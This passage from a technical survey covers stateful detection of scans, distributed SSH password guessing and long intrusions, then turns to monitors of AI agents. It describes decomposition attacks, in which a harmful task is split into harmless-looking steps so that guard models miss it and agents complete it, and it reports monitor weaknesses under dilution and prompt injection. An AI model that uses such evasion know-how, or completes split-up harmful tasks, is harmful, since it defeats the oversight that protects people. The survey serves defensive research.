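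### When successes cancel failures

The rule that protects busy, harmless sources is also the test's main weakness. Each success cancels a failure, so if the two alternate, the ratio never reaches either bound. This dilution works at any scanning speed. Jung and colleagues concede that evading the test is "not so difficult" for an attacker who already knows of some working servers at the site. They suggest giving less weight to successes that don't fit the usual pattern of legitimate visits, but the detector would first have to learn that pattern.

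The original design made the weakness worse, because a source that reached the lower bound was no longer watched. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, needed to change this. They were looking for infected machines inside a network, and such a machine may behave well for months before a worm reaches it. Their solution was to stop the ratio from falling below 1:

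new ratio = max(1, old ratio × factor for the latest outcome)

Suppose a machine has three successes and then four failures. With the factors of 4 and 1/4, the original ratio falls to 1/64 and climbs back only to 4, far below the alarm threshold. With the floor, the ratio stays at 1 during the successes and reaches 256 after the failures, because successes no longer build up credit against later failures. Schechter and colleagues prove that the floor gives the same alarms as starting a new test at every contact and reading the outcomes backward from the latest one.

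Because of the floor, the test never clears a harmless machine for good, so every new contact is another chance of a false alarm. Schechter and colleagues therefore set the false alarm probability for each test at 0.00005, which raises the upper bound to 19,800. They also assumed different success rates, under which each failure multiplies the ratio by 3. With these settings, it takes ten failures in a row to raise an alarm, compared with four under the earlier settings.

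The sequential test found 11 of the 12 infected machines in traffic recorded at an internet provider in 2003 and 2004, with more than 400 active machines in each recording. A rival method, which limited each machine to about one new contact a second and raised an alarm when too many contacts were waiting, found 5. The sequential test caught one slow scanner after 10 new contacts, while the rival method took 526. But the sequential test raised 34 alarms, compared with 10 for the rival. Seventeen of the 34 came from file-sharing programs, which also try many machines that don't answer, and six were plain mistakes.

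At least three of those mistakes seem to have come from one temporary outage that made many web servers unreachable at once. The test multiplies failures together as if each were independent evidence, so when one fault causes them all, the ratio greatly overstates how suspicious the machine is.

The floor limits how far old successes can lower a machine's ratio, but new successes between the failures still lower it. Schechter and colleagues suggest a separate test for each type of service, so that successful web connections can't offset failures on other services. This helps less with web scans, because harmless web connections are easy to make. Mell and Harang (2013) found that an attacker who knew the original test was in use could evade it completely from a single address. They also found that three changes would leave only evasion by cooperating sources, but would require more computation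 and memory.

Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, simplified the test to run on cheap, fast network hardware, where it could stop a scanning machine after fewer than ten attempts. Researchers also began to use speed as evidence again, because a failed connection often becomes apparent only after a few seconds without a reply, and in that time a fast worm can contact thousands of machines. Schechter and colleagues combined their test with a limit on new contacts, which a machine could raise by making successful ones. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, applied a sequential test to the rate of new contacts. That test is designed for worms that spread quickly, and a slow scan gives it little evidence.

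## Password guessing shared among many machines

A scan detector that keeps a separate record for each source cannot add up the failures of machines that work together. Password guessers have exploited this since at least 2007 by giving each of many machines a small part of the work.

These attacks usually target SSH (Secure Shell), the standard way to log in to a remote computer and give it commands. Programs such as DenyHosts and fail2ban protect SSH servers by blocking any machine with too many failed logins within a set time. Javed (2016) points out in *Detecting Credential Compromise in Enterprise Networks* that the limit has to leave room for people who mistype or forget their passwords. It therefore does not stop a machine that makes only a few attempts.

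*Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from different addresses. *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) describes a larger case from the summer of 2010, when 5,568 machines made 23,009 attempts on two decoy servers in Norway over 56 days, or about four per machine. Hansteen attributes these attempts to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Keeping each machine's record for longer would hardly have helped, because most machines made so few attempts.

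### Watching the whole site

Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, describe a detector that at first ignores who is trying to log in. It divides all password login attempts on a site's servers, in order, into batches of 100 and counts the failures in each. At the laboratory they studied, legitimate users failed about 7 times in 100. An attack shared among many machines raises the failure rate even if no single machine stands out.

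The detector measures the failure rate over batches of logins instead of fixed periods because a rate based on few logins is unreliable. Two failures in four logins could easily be chance, but 25 in 50 would be much less likely to be. Batches also fill faster during a heavy attack, so the alarm comes sooner.

To distinguish a lasting rise from chance, the detector uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from factory quality control that dates from 1954. After each batch, it updates a score:

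new score = max(0, old score + failures in the batch − normal failures − allowance)

The allowance keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. A rule of thumb sets it at half the rise that the detector should find. Javed and Paxson wanted to find a rise of 10 failures per batch, so they set the allowance at 5. With 7 normal failures, the score therefore rises only when a batch contains more than 12. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds 20, as in this invented example:

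| Batch | Failures | Failures minus 12 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 19 | 7 | 15 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 19 |
| 7 | 18 | 6 | 25 (alarm) |

Legitimate users could occasionally produce any one of these batches, but five high ones in a row are much less likely. The floor at zero serves the same purpose as in Schechter and colleagues' scan test, when that test's likelihood ratio is expressed as a logarithm.

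### Choosing the threshold

Javed and Paxson calculated how many batches the score would take, on average, to reach various thresholds. They modeled it as a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on its current value and chance. If R is the matrix of probabilities of moving between scores below the threshold, the average number of batches from each starting score is

(I − R)⁻¹ 1 = (I + R + R² + …) 1

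Here I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The terms of the sum give the probability that the score is still below the threshold after 0, 1, 2, ... batches.

| Threshold | Average batches until detection of 10 extra failures per batch | Average batches until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 144 |
| 20 | 5 | 3,720 |
| 30 | 7 | 99,548 |
| 40 | 9 | 2,643,440 |

Each 10-point increase in the threshold delays detection by only two batches but makes false alarms about 26 times rarer. The laboratory filled about five batches a day, so a monitor with a threshold of 20 should detect such an attack in about a day.

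The detector should also produce one false alarm about every two years, or four in the eight years of the study. Javed and Paxson give an expected total of 16, which does not follow from their table. The detector raised 12 false alarms on data from which they had removed attackers and automated logins. That is still very few, but it is three times the calculated number, which suggests that the model was too optimistic, possibly because it treats batches as independent. A user who has forgotten a password can fail in several batches in a row.

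The model allows for related failures within a batch. If every login failed independently with a probability of 7%, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 failures per batch, but the fitted value was 4.24. Users differ in how often they fail, and one failure can make the same user's next failure more likely. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, which draws a failure probability for each batch from a beta distribution and then uses it to draw the number of failures. A designer who assumed independence would underestimate normal variation and set the threshold too low.

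Measuring normal login failures was circular, because the researchers first had to remove the slow attackers that the detector was supposed to find. They excluded every machine that had never logged in successfully, assuming that legitimate users rarely keep trying without ever succeeding. They also removed a few machines with very high failure rates.

### From an alarm to a list of machines

An alarm shows only that the site has too many failed logins. The detector then leaves out the machine with the most failures and repeats the calculation. If the alarm disappears, that machine was responsible and there is no shared attack. About three quarters of the alarms ended this way.

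For the remaining alarms, the detector next discards failed logins that look like honest mistakes. It ignores failures under a username the machine has already logged in with, since its user has no need to guess that password, and failures under a username that differs from such a name by one character. This leaves new users who made mistakes, attackers working alone and the machines that took part in the shared attack.

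To separate them, Javed and Paxson look for "coordination glue", usually a common set of servers or usernames. They draw one graph connecting each machine to the servers it tried and another connecting it to the usernames. Machines that worked together should form a cluster with many connections inside it and few to the rest of the graph. The researchers did this step by hand, which was practical because so few alarms were left. They note that a reliable automatic test for participants would probably have made the site-wide detector unnecessary, since they could have used the test to judge each machine directly.

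### Thirty-five campaigns in eight years

Javed and Paxson studied 12.9 million login attempts, about 5.4 million of them with passwords, on 2,243 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory from January 2005 to December 2012. They first removed 7,476 machines that had failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour without succeeding, because a simple limit on failed logins would catch those.

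In the remaining data, the detector and the manual analysis produced 99 reports of shared attacks, of which 9 were false alarms. Many of the other 90 were parts of the same campaign, since attackers often stopped for hours or days and then returned. The researchers grouped these reports into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 machines by matching the servers the attackers had tried or the dates of attacks on the username "root". Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently missed one of them.

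The longest attack lasted about a month and a half, and some campaigns returned over several months. The table shows six of the 35.

| Campaign | Attacking machines | Laboratory machines contacted | Average attempts per attacking machine per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–November 2007 (broke in unnoticed) | 431 | 133 | 75 |
| September 2008 | 88 | 12 | 9 |
| November 2008–April 2009 | 1,097 | 22 | 16 |
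| October–November 2009 | 1,734 | 5 | 6 |
| June–August 2010 | 7,445 | 1,494 | 91 |
| July 2012 | 2 | 53,219 | 20,844 |

Some of these attacks were conspicuous overall, but they escaped the usual limits because those limits apply to one server at a time, and an attacking machine made only about two attempts per server per hour on average. A monitor that added up each machine's activity across the whole laboratory could have found many of them. Javed and Paxson name three campaigns that would have escaped such a monitor too, the second, third and fourth in the table. The study is therefore strong evidence against keeping separate records on each server, but only a few of its campaigns also required a monitor to combine the records of different attacking machines.

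The September 2008 campaign tried six usernames, all valid at the laboratory, and did not appear at any of the four other sites checked. Sixteen of the 35 campaigns did appear elsewhere. On average, about 70% of the machines in those 16 campaigns appeared at more than one site in the same period. Sharing addresses could therefore have helped sites against these campaigns, but not against one that targeted a single laboratory.

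The procedure listed only 37 harmless machines as attackers. The true number may be higher, because the researchers counted a machine as hostile if it never logged in successfully afterwards, which could also happen when a legitimate user gave up. They also had no complete list of attacks, so they could not measure the detector's recall.

### Scans that fit together

*Coordinated Scan Detection* (Gates, 2009) starts from individual scanners instead of a site-wide total. Machines that share a port scan gain little from checking the same addresses, so their scans should together cover much of the network with little overlap. This resembles the set covering problem in mathematics, which is to find the smallest number of sets that together contain every element.

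The program begins with a small scan and repeatedly adds others, giving priority to small ones that overlap little with those already chosen. It removes scans that become redundant. At the end, it reports a coordinated scan if the chosen group covers enough of a continuous range of addresses, with few gaps and little overlap.

Gates ran 87 experiments to test a program that detects coordinated scans. Each experiment mixed one coordinated scan with 100 to 1,000 unrelated scans from live networks. The coordinated scans used two publicly available tools and 2 to 100 machines. The program found 61 of the 87 coordinated scans (70%) and identified every participating machine in 47 of those. In the other 26 experiments, it found none of the participants. It reported an average of about one false group per experiment.

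More unrelated scans made detection harder. According to the statistical model Gates fitted to the results, the program would find a scan of one port across the whole network by 50 machines 95% of the time among 100 unrelated scans, but only 63% of the time among 1,000. A slow shared scan is therefore harder to detect even if the program never discards a record, because a longer period contains more unrelated scans. Adding machines to the scan made detection more likely.

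That advantage depends on another detector first recognizing each participant as a scanner. If the work is divided so finely that the detector misses the individual machines, the program has nothing to combine. Javed and Paxson avoid this problem by looking for the combined effect first and then for the participants.

Later researchers have used other similarities to link password guessers. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr (2019), in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, try to identify the guessing software, reasoning that an attacker will probably run the same software on every machine. Islam, Bohuk and colleagues (2023), in *Araña*, found 29 clusters of attacks among more than 34 million login requests at two large universities. Many involved compromised accounts that the universities' security engineers had not known about.

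### What a shared target can reveal

The site-wide detector works because it groups evidence by target instead of by source. An attacker can switch to new machines, but every guess must still reach one of the site's servers, where the site can record it. Most guesses are wrong, and failed logins are easy to count and fairly rare among legitimate users.

A monitor of AI agents could also group activity by target, such as a database that several sessions or accounts access. But an agent that copies records it has permission to read produces no failed logins. Parts of a harmful task may also have different targets, in which case the monitor would need another way to link them, such as grouping accounts by the content of their requests.

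A monitor can also miss an attack if it counts events separately for each target. Many services lock an account after a few wrong passwords, which stops an attacker who concentrates on one account. Herley and Schechter (2019) explain in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* that this does little against guesses spread over many accounts. At the largest providers, attackers could send millions or even billions of guesses without triggering a lockout.

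Evidence about a target lets a defender act before identifying the attackers. *SSHafe* (Mitra, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks the account under attack and directs its owner to a secure way of changing the password. In the paper's tests, the system detected and suppressed guessing within ten seconds. However, an attacker may deliberately trigger any such block to keep the owner out.

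Even a site-wide count misses a campaign too small to stand out from normal failures. Javed and Paxson put this limit at an average of 45 attempts a day for the laboratory, or nine per batch. The limit applies to the whole campaign, so adding machines does not raise it. Spread over the laboratory's 4,364 users, 45 attempts a day would be fewer than four guesses per user per year, which could still find a very weak password.

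The limit grows with the amount of legitimate activity. At a site with a million logins a day, nine attempts per hundred logins would be 90,000 a day. A smaller allowance would make the detector more sensitive, but it would also cause more false alarms because normal fluctuations would add up more easily. Javed and Paxson chose their settings partly based on how many alarms an analyst could investigate.

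## Intrusions that last for months

Port scans and password guesses repeat one kind of action, so a monitor can find them by counting, but the steps of a long intrusion differ from one another. An intruder may get in through a flaw in a web browser, install a program, leave it idle for weeks, and then use it to read documents and send them out. A monitor has to connect these steps even when a lot of ordinary activity lies between them.

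### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. In the intrusions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs. Intrusions that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, the record of how it began is gone.

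The median covers only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated. It is also an imperfect measure of how well defenders detect intruders, because intruders revealed themselves in 14% of all cases and in 44% of ransomware cases, where they want to be paid. Dwell time also does not show how far apart the steps were, since an intruder who stays for 122 days may be active on all of them.

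Findings differ between samples. Davison (2026), in *Missed incidents and threat response gaps compromise businesses*, reports that malicious activity had lasted more than three months in 31% of the incidents analyzed by a division of the security company Kaspersky.

### Joining steps by cause

A provenance graph is a record of how information moved through a computer. Its nodes are running programs, files and network connections, and its edges are events such as reading or writing a file, sending data or starting a program. Each edge points in the direction that information or control flowed. The events come from the operating system's logs.

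Suppose a browser saves a file in March, someone runs that file in May, and the resulting program reads a list of passwords and sends data to an outside address. In the graph, a path leads from the browser through the file and the program to the outside address. The path has the same number of edges whether the file sat unused for a minute or for two months. A monitor can therefore link the steps by their dependencies, even when they are far apart in time, but it must still have the March record or a summary of it.

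### Keeping the whole graph

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that keeps the whole graph in memory, using less than five bytes per event on average. Expert-written rules pick out suspicious events and assign each to one of seven stages of an attack, from the first break-in to the removal of traces. Most rules have a prerequisite. For example, reading a sensitive file counts only if information has flowed to the reading program from one that showed signs of a break-in. HOLMES marks everything that depends on these earlier steps with pointers back to them, so it doesn't have to search millions of old events each time.

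It then scores each group of connected steps:

threat score = S₁^1.1 × S₂^1.2 × … × S₇^1.7

S is the severity of a stage's worst step, from 2 for low to 10 for critical, or 1 if the stage is empty. A single low-severity step in the first stage scores 2^1.1, or about 2.1. One of the test attacks had severities of 10, 6, 1, 8, 1, 8 and 6, which gives a score of about 1.16 million. The score never decays. Repeating a step does not raise it, because only the worst step in each stage counts.

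A graph that keeps everything eventually connects nearly everything, a problem known as dependence explosion. If an intruder controls a web server, the server's log file depends on the intruder, and so does any program that reads the log and whatever that program writes. HOLMES limits this by estimating how many programs an intruder would have to take over separately to control a whole path. A program and the programs it starts count as one, while the path through the log file to an unrelated program counts as two. In the tests, HOLMES ignored paths with a count above three, so it would still have considered the log-file path. It also learned from four days of harmless activity which suspicious-looking events were routine.

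The test data came from DARPA, the US defense research agency, which had one team attack computers while other teams recorded what happened on them. The recordings covered a total of 20 days and included nine attacks on seven machines. The attacks scored between 608 and 4.6 million, and no harmless activity scored above 338. Any threshold between 338 and 608 would have separated the attacks from the harmless activity, but the researchers could choose such a threshold only after seeing the scores.

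A two-week live test was fairer, because the researchers set the threshold at 1,378 beforehand and did not know what attacks to expect. They observed no missed attacks, but some administrators caused false alarms by logging in from unfamiliar addresses. Two more weeks of harmless activity caused no false alarms. The attack that had scored 608, which was incomplete and did no harm, would have stayed below the live threshold.

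Memory use grew almost in proportion to the number of events, and a single machine can produce tens of millions a day. At ten million events a day and five bytes per event, 393 days of events would take up almost 20 gigabytes for one machine and nearly 2 terabytes for a hundred.

### Summarizing the past

*UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) keeps memory use low by counting patterns. It gives each node a label that describes what lies up to three steps upstream, counts how often each label occurs, and compresses the counts into a "sketch" of 2,000 numbers. During training on harmless activity, it groups similar sketches into states, such as starting up or serving requests, and records the order in which the states occur. After training, it raises an alarm when a sketch fits neither the current state nor a possible next one. Memory use peaked at about 680 megabytes in one experiment.

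The counts decay exponentially as new events arrive. Han and colleagues argue that old events keep their full weight if current activity depends on them. When a program uses an old file, for example, the file's history becomes part of a new label, which the detector counts as new. But the labels reach back only three steps, so events further up a long chain still lose weight. In one of their experiments, slow decay worked better than keeping all counts at full weight or dropping them at once.

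UNICORN does not update its model while in use, so an intruder can't gradually train the model to accept an attack. For the same reason, new but legitimate behavior can cause false alarms until someone retrains the model on data known to be clean.

*KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) instead stores a state of 100 numbers for each node. A neural network updates this state with every event that involves the node, so new events gradually overwrite the traces of old ones. The detector uses the states to predict the type of each new event. A large prediction error means the event is unusual.

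KAIROS links these unusual events over time. It divides the record into 15-minute windows and lists the rare nodes involved in unusual events in each. Windows that share a listed node join the same queue, however far apart they are. Each window gets the average of its largest errors, and the queue's score is the product of these averages. If three windows had averages of 3, the score would rise from 3 to 9 to 27, passing a threshold of 20 at the third window. A rare but harmless program that keeps behaving unusually can also reach the threshold.

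An alarm comes with a small graph of the suspected attack. In one DARPA recording, the graph reduced 32.4 million events to about 30, which an analyst can check by hand.

### What the test results are worth

The table compares the published results. Precision is the share of alarms that are real.

| Detector | Test data | What the scores count | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLMES | Nine DARPA attacks | Groups of connected steps | 1.00 | 1.00 |
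| UNICORN | Three DARPA datasets | Whole recordings | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| UNICORN | Two simulated attacks on a software build server | Whole recordings | 0.96 and 0.80 | 0.85 and 0.75 |
| KAIROS | Seven DARPA datasets | 15-minute windows | 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.82 |
| KAIROS | One laboratory dataset | Whole recordings | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rows can't be used to rank the detectors, because flagging the right recording is much easier than flagging the right 15 minutes. Some of the numbers are also based on very little data. UNICORN had perfect precision on one DARPA dataset, but that dataset had only two harmless recordings, which had to be used for both training and testing. The build-server results are more informative, because Han and colleagues designed the attacks to resemble normal work. Those results correspond to about four and seven false alarms for every 25 harmless recordings.

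KAIROS had its lowest precision on a dataset where nine of the 16 windows it flagged were labeled harmless. Cheng and colleagues reclassified all nine because they involved a program that the intruder had taken over earlier and that had since returned to normal work. This is reasonable, since a compromised program remains a risk, but they made the change by hand after seeing the results. On the largest dataset, before any such correction, KAIROS wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless windows, or slightly more than one a day at 96 windows per day.

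None of these tests lasted for months. The longest recording in the HOLMES dataset covered eight days, its live test lasted two weeks, and each build-server experiment ran for three days. The results therefore support linking steps across hours or days. The same logic should work over longer gaps, but software updates, new programs and accidental connections would accumulate.

Long intrusions also undermine the assumption that a detector's training data contain no attacks. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that attackers may have entered a machine before anyone installed the detector, which then learns some of their behavior as normal. They tested five detectors, including KAIROS, on data from a technology company's customers. On two real attacks, the detectors averaged 61% and 57% on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. When harmless activity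 changed often, three of the five wrongly flagged more than 23% of it.

In one test by Xiao and colleagues, KAIROS found 42 of 44 malicious nodes on a Windows machine, though it also flagged 12% of the harmless ones. After training on a different machine, it found only 16.5 of the 44 on average. To compare KAIROS with the other detectors, they scored individual events and left out the queues it uses to link unusual events. The results are therefore evidence against its way of recognizing unusual events, but they don't measure how well it links them.

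Detectors' reported scores can be misleading. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examined ThreaTrace, a related detector with a reported precision of 0.938. Only seven of its 994 alarms pointed to a node that its own labels counted as part of the attack, but the scoring rule also gave credit for attack nodes near an alarm. The paper also found that the released KAIROS program had fixed alarm thresholds for each day, with no documentation of their source. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) found that several detectors detected attacks but gave too little context for investigators to follow up. Researchers have also deceived such detectors by making an attack imitate normal activity.

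### Where the chain breaks

A provenance graph can join two steps only if the monitor recorded everything between them. For example, an intruder may steal a password and use it a month later to log in from another computer. The password passed through the intruder's own machine, which the monitor doesn't record, so the graph shows no connection between the theft and the login. Milajerdi and colleagues describe a similar problem when an intruder enters in several places. HOLMES tracks each entry separately and joins them only if information later flows between them.

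Parts of an organization's own network can be just as invisible. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that long-term intruders favor routers, other devices at the network's edge, and the systems that run virtual machines. Many of these cannot run standard security software, and the edge devices have little storage for evidence. Some intruders also delete logs. Sending logs to a separate store as soon as they are written protects them, but this does not help with devices that keep no logs.

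### A comparable record for AI agents

For an AI agent, the nodes would be prompts, documents, tool calls, stored memories, files and messages to other agents. The edges would show which of these supplied the content of each action. Ordinary system logs are not enough, because they may show that an agent read two files and sent a message, but not which file the message drew on.

An agent is especially prone to dependence explosion because the model works from its whole context. In principle, every action depends on everything the model has read in that session. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) narrows these dependencies by recording a source for each argument of a tool call, such as the recipient and the text of an email. It treats a value with no identifiable source as hostile.

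For a monitor to connect steps in different sessions, the record must also remain after the agent's context is cleared. A note that an agent saves in one session and reads in another therefore needs a permanent identifier and a list of its sources. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, an auditing system that preserves this history when content is stored and restores it when an agent retrieves the content. In 400 test scenarios its developers built, the system found 93.5% of the flows from a source to a later action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real.

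These links are less certain than those in an operating system's log, which records whether a program read a file. NeuroTaint partly relies on a language model to judge whether a text influenced an action. If a plan consisted of five flows and the errors were independent, a monitor with 93.5% recall would find all five about 71% of the time.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also combining tool-call histories with records of how trustworthy each source is and what each action changed. It presents this as the next step for the field, not as something existing systems already do. When actions are far apart in time, the record would also need to identify the account and agent behind each one and keep the version of each file or memory that the agent used. This record would be hard to keep for months because it would contain much of what users type.

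Even a complete record of this kind has the same gap as a provenance graph on a computer. If a person copies an agent's answer into a private document and pastes part of it into a session on a new account weeks later, no recorded flow connects the two sessions.

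## AI agent monitors that follow a single session

In a decomposition attack, a person splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless and asks an AI agent to do them. This is easiest for a stateful monitor to catch when all the steps arrive in one conversation, because a single record holds every step in order and the monitor doesn't have to link separate records.

### Judging the steps one at a time

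*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, chat and cloud storage. The tasks include stealing data, falsifying audit records and committing financial crimes. A language model divided each task into three to nine steps, with an average of six. The researchers then gave the steps one at a time to three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

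The guards labeled 96.5% to 97.3% of the steps benign. Each task had six steps, so the guards flagged something in at most about a fifth of the tasks. In a random sample of 150 steps, human labels agreed with the guards' labels 95% to 99% of the time, so single steps seldom contained evidence of harm, and a better guard would not have helped much. However, the benchmark's design required steps that looked harmless, so the results show that harmful tasks can be divided this way but don't measure how often real attackers manage it.

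An agent's own safety training has the same weakness. Six of the seven agents tested refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole. When the steps arrived in separate conversations, the same six refused at least one step in only 6% to 17% of the tasks and fully completed 43% to 68%. Attackers have a reason to split tasks instead of using a model that never refuses, because a small model with its refusals removed accepted all 253 tasks but completed none.

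### Judging the conversation so far

A sequential monitor is a second language model that judges the conversation again after every new step. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026) tested small, cheap models in this role. The monitor works from the conversation text instead of a running score, so its record of earlier steps does not decay during the session.

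Rereading gets expensive as a conversation grows. If all steps are equally long, a monitor that rereads everything after each of n steps reads

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

steps in total. That is 28 for a conversation of seven steps and 5,050 for one of a hundred. Reusing stored computation for the earlier text lowers the cost, but a small model is still attractive.

The paper's dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks covering agent work, question answering and image generation. Each task also has a version split into harmless-looking steps, and these attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. In a defense the paper calls "surprisingly easy", a small monitor with a carefully written prompt defended successfully in 93% of cases. It beat the guard model Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also held up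 when the researchers mixed in many random tasks and used automated attacks against it.

Largely the same team had been much more pessimistic in a 2025 workshop paper, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues). They tested off-the-shelf language models as monitors on 50 agent tasks. The best monitor distinguished harmful from harmless intentions with 86% accuracy. Adding unrelated harmless steps made the monitors far less accurate, and neither simple prompt changes nor combining several models helped reliably. More capable models were not necessarily better monitors. The researchers called for monitors trained specifically for the task.

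Between the two papers, the test grew from 50 tasks to 4,634. The rise from 86% to 93% means little by itself, because the first figure is an accuracy measured on 50 cases, uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the second is a defense success rate. The change in the results for dilution is more important. Judging after every step may explain part of it, because later harmless steps can't mislead a monitor that has already raised an alarm. Repeated judging also gives the monitor several chances to notice an attack, though each one is another chance of a false alarm. The 2026 monitor also had a more carefully written prompt, and it did not need the special training that the workshop paper had called for.

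### A second test of the same idea

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tried the 2026 paper's prompts and some of their own on newer models. They started from 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests in DecomposedHarm. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools' output.

The table compares two of their monitors, one that reads only the agent's current message and one that reads the whole conversation. It gives the recall each reached while flagging at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

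| Model used as monitor | Recall, current message only | Recall, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.0% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69.7% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 83.6% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 80.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 35.0% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 96.7% |

Every model did better when it saw the whole conversation instead of single messages. The smallest model, with about 2 billion parameters, caught nearly as many attacks with the whole conversation as GPT-5.6 Luna did with single messages.

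The test probably understates how much memory can help a monitor. Monitors that read single messages did far better here than DecompBench would suggest, partly because they read what the agent did as well as what the user asked. The agent also did something concretely harmful in about nine out of ten of the harmful conversations, so many of the steps did not look harmless on their own. A monitor without memory has much less evidence when every step looks harmless.

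The results also cast doubt on how much the careful prompt mattered, since a newer model apparently needs little more than the conversation and a direct question. With Gemma as the monitor, the plainest prompt from the 2026 paper caught 94% of the attacks. Prompts that added a list of harm categories or asked for hypotheses about the user's goal caught about 93%. Prompts with worked examples did worse, because they flagged more than 10% of the harmless conversations at every usable threshold.

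In a diluted version of the test, harmless requests filled about half of the gaps between harmful ones, and recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The dilution was mild, adding about three harmless requests to a typical series of seven. But *Classifier Context Rot* reports that leading models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often in very long transcripts.

Both tests use harmful requests from the same dataset, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Pramod and colleagues say the second test replicates only the direction of the effect. Gemma also wrote every conversation, though the other models' results make it unlikely that the advantage of memory comes from Gemma recognizing its own writing.

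### False alarms and what the monitor judges

A 10% false positive rate would be far too high for most real traffic, because attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false. With the rate limited to 2%, Gemma had no usable threshold in five of its six main tests, which covered two kinds of attack.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's trained classifiers for defending against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier version judged inputs and outputs separately, while the new one judges each part of the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the new version, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier one. That is about half the rate, but two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

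The new version initially cost about 50% more to run because it used a larger model to judge the answers. The final system runs a very cheap first check and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more thorough one. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic. However, it covers a narrow subject, and the harm is in the text of the answer. An agent's harmful actions can look exactly like ordinary work, which makes such a low rate harder to reach.

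How much memory helps a monitor also depends on what the monitor has to judge. The sequential monitor in the table judges whether the requests, taken together, show harmful intent. This works when the user is the attacker, but not against prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in a document or email that the agent reads. The hidden instruction stays in the record whether or not the agent obeys it, so Gemma ranked conversations where the agent obeyed above those where it refused only 52% of the time, which is about chance.

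Pramod and colleagues then asked whether the agent's latest action was harmful, using the rest of the conversation only as context. The 52% rose to 98.5%, while Gemma's recall on decomposition attacks, including the diluted ones, fell only from 96% to 94%. Asking about the latest action is clearly better for a monitor meant to stop an agent's harmful actions.

The difference also shows when an agent recognizes an attack and refuses to continue. On most models, the monitor that judged intent flagged 82% to 99% of such conversations, often because of the refusal itself. These flags may help a company decide whether to review an account, but they are false alarms if the monitor's job is to stop the agent from doing harm.

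In the main comparisons, at most 3% of harmful conversations got their first alarm too late, after the agent had carried out the harmful goal. Early alarms were much more common. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 concerned preparation for a later harmful step, two concerned actions that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake. They count early alarms as errors because blocking too soon disrupts legitimate work, but stopping a real attack during preparation is a good outcome.

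### A running score instead of rereading

A program can also follow a session with a few stored numbers. Chitan (2026), in *Session Risk Memory (SRM)*, describes an addition to a stateless monitor that uses fixed rules to give each action a risk between 0 and 1. Some jobs involve risky-looking actions all the time, such as a security analyst's access reviews. Session Risk Memory therefore uses the first three actions to estimate a baseline for the session, and afterwards counts only risk above it:

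excess risk = max(0, risk of the action − baseline)

new session risk = 0.75 × old session risk + 0.25 × excess risk

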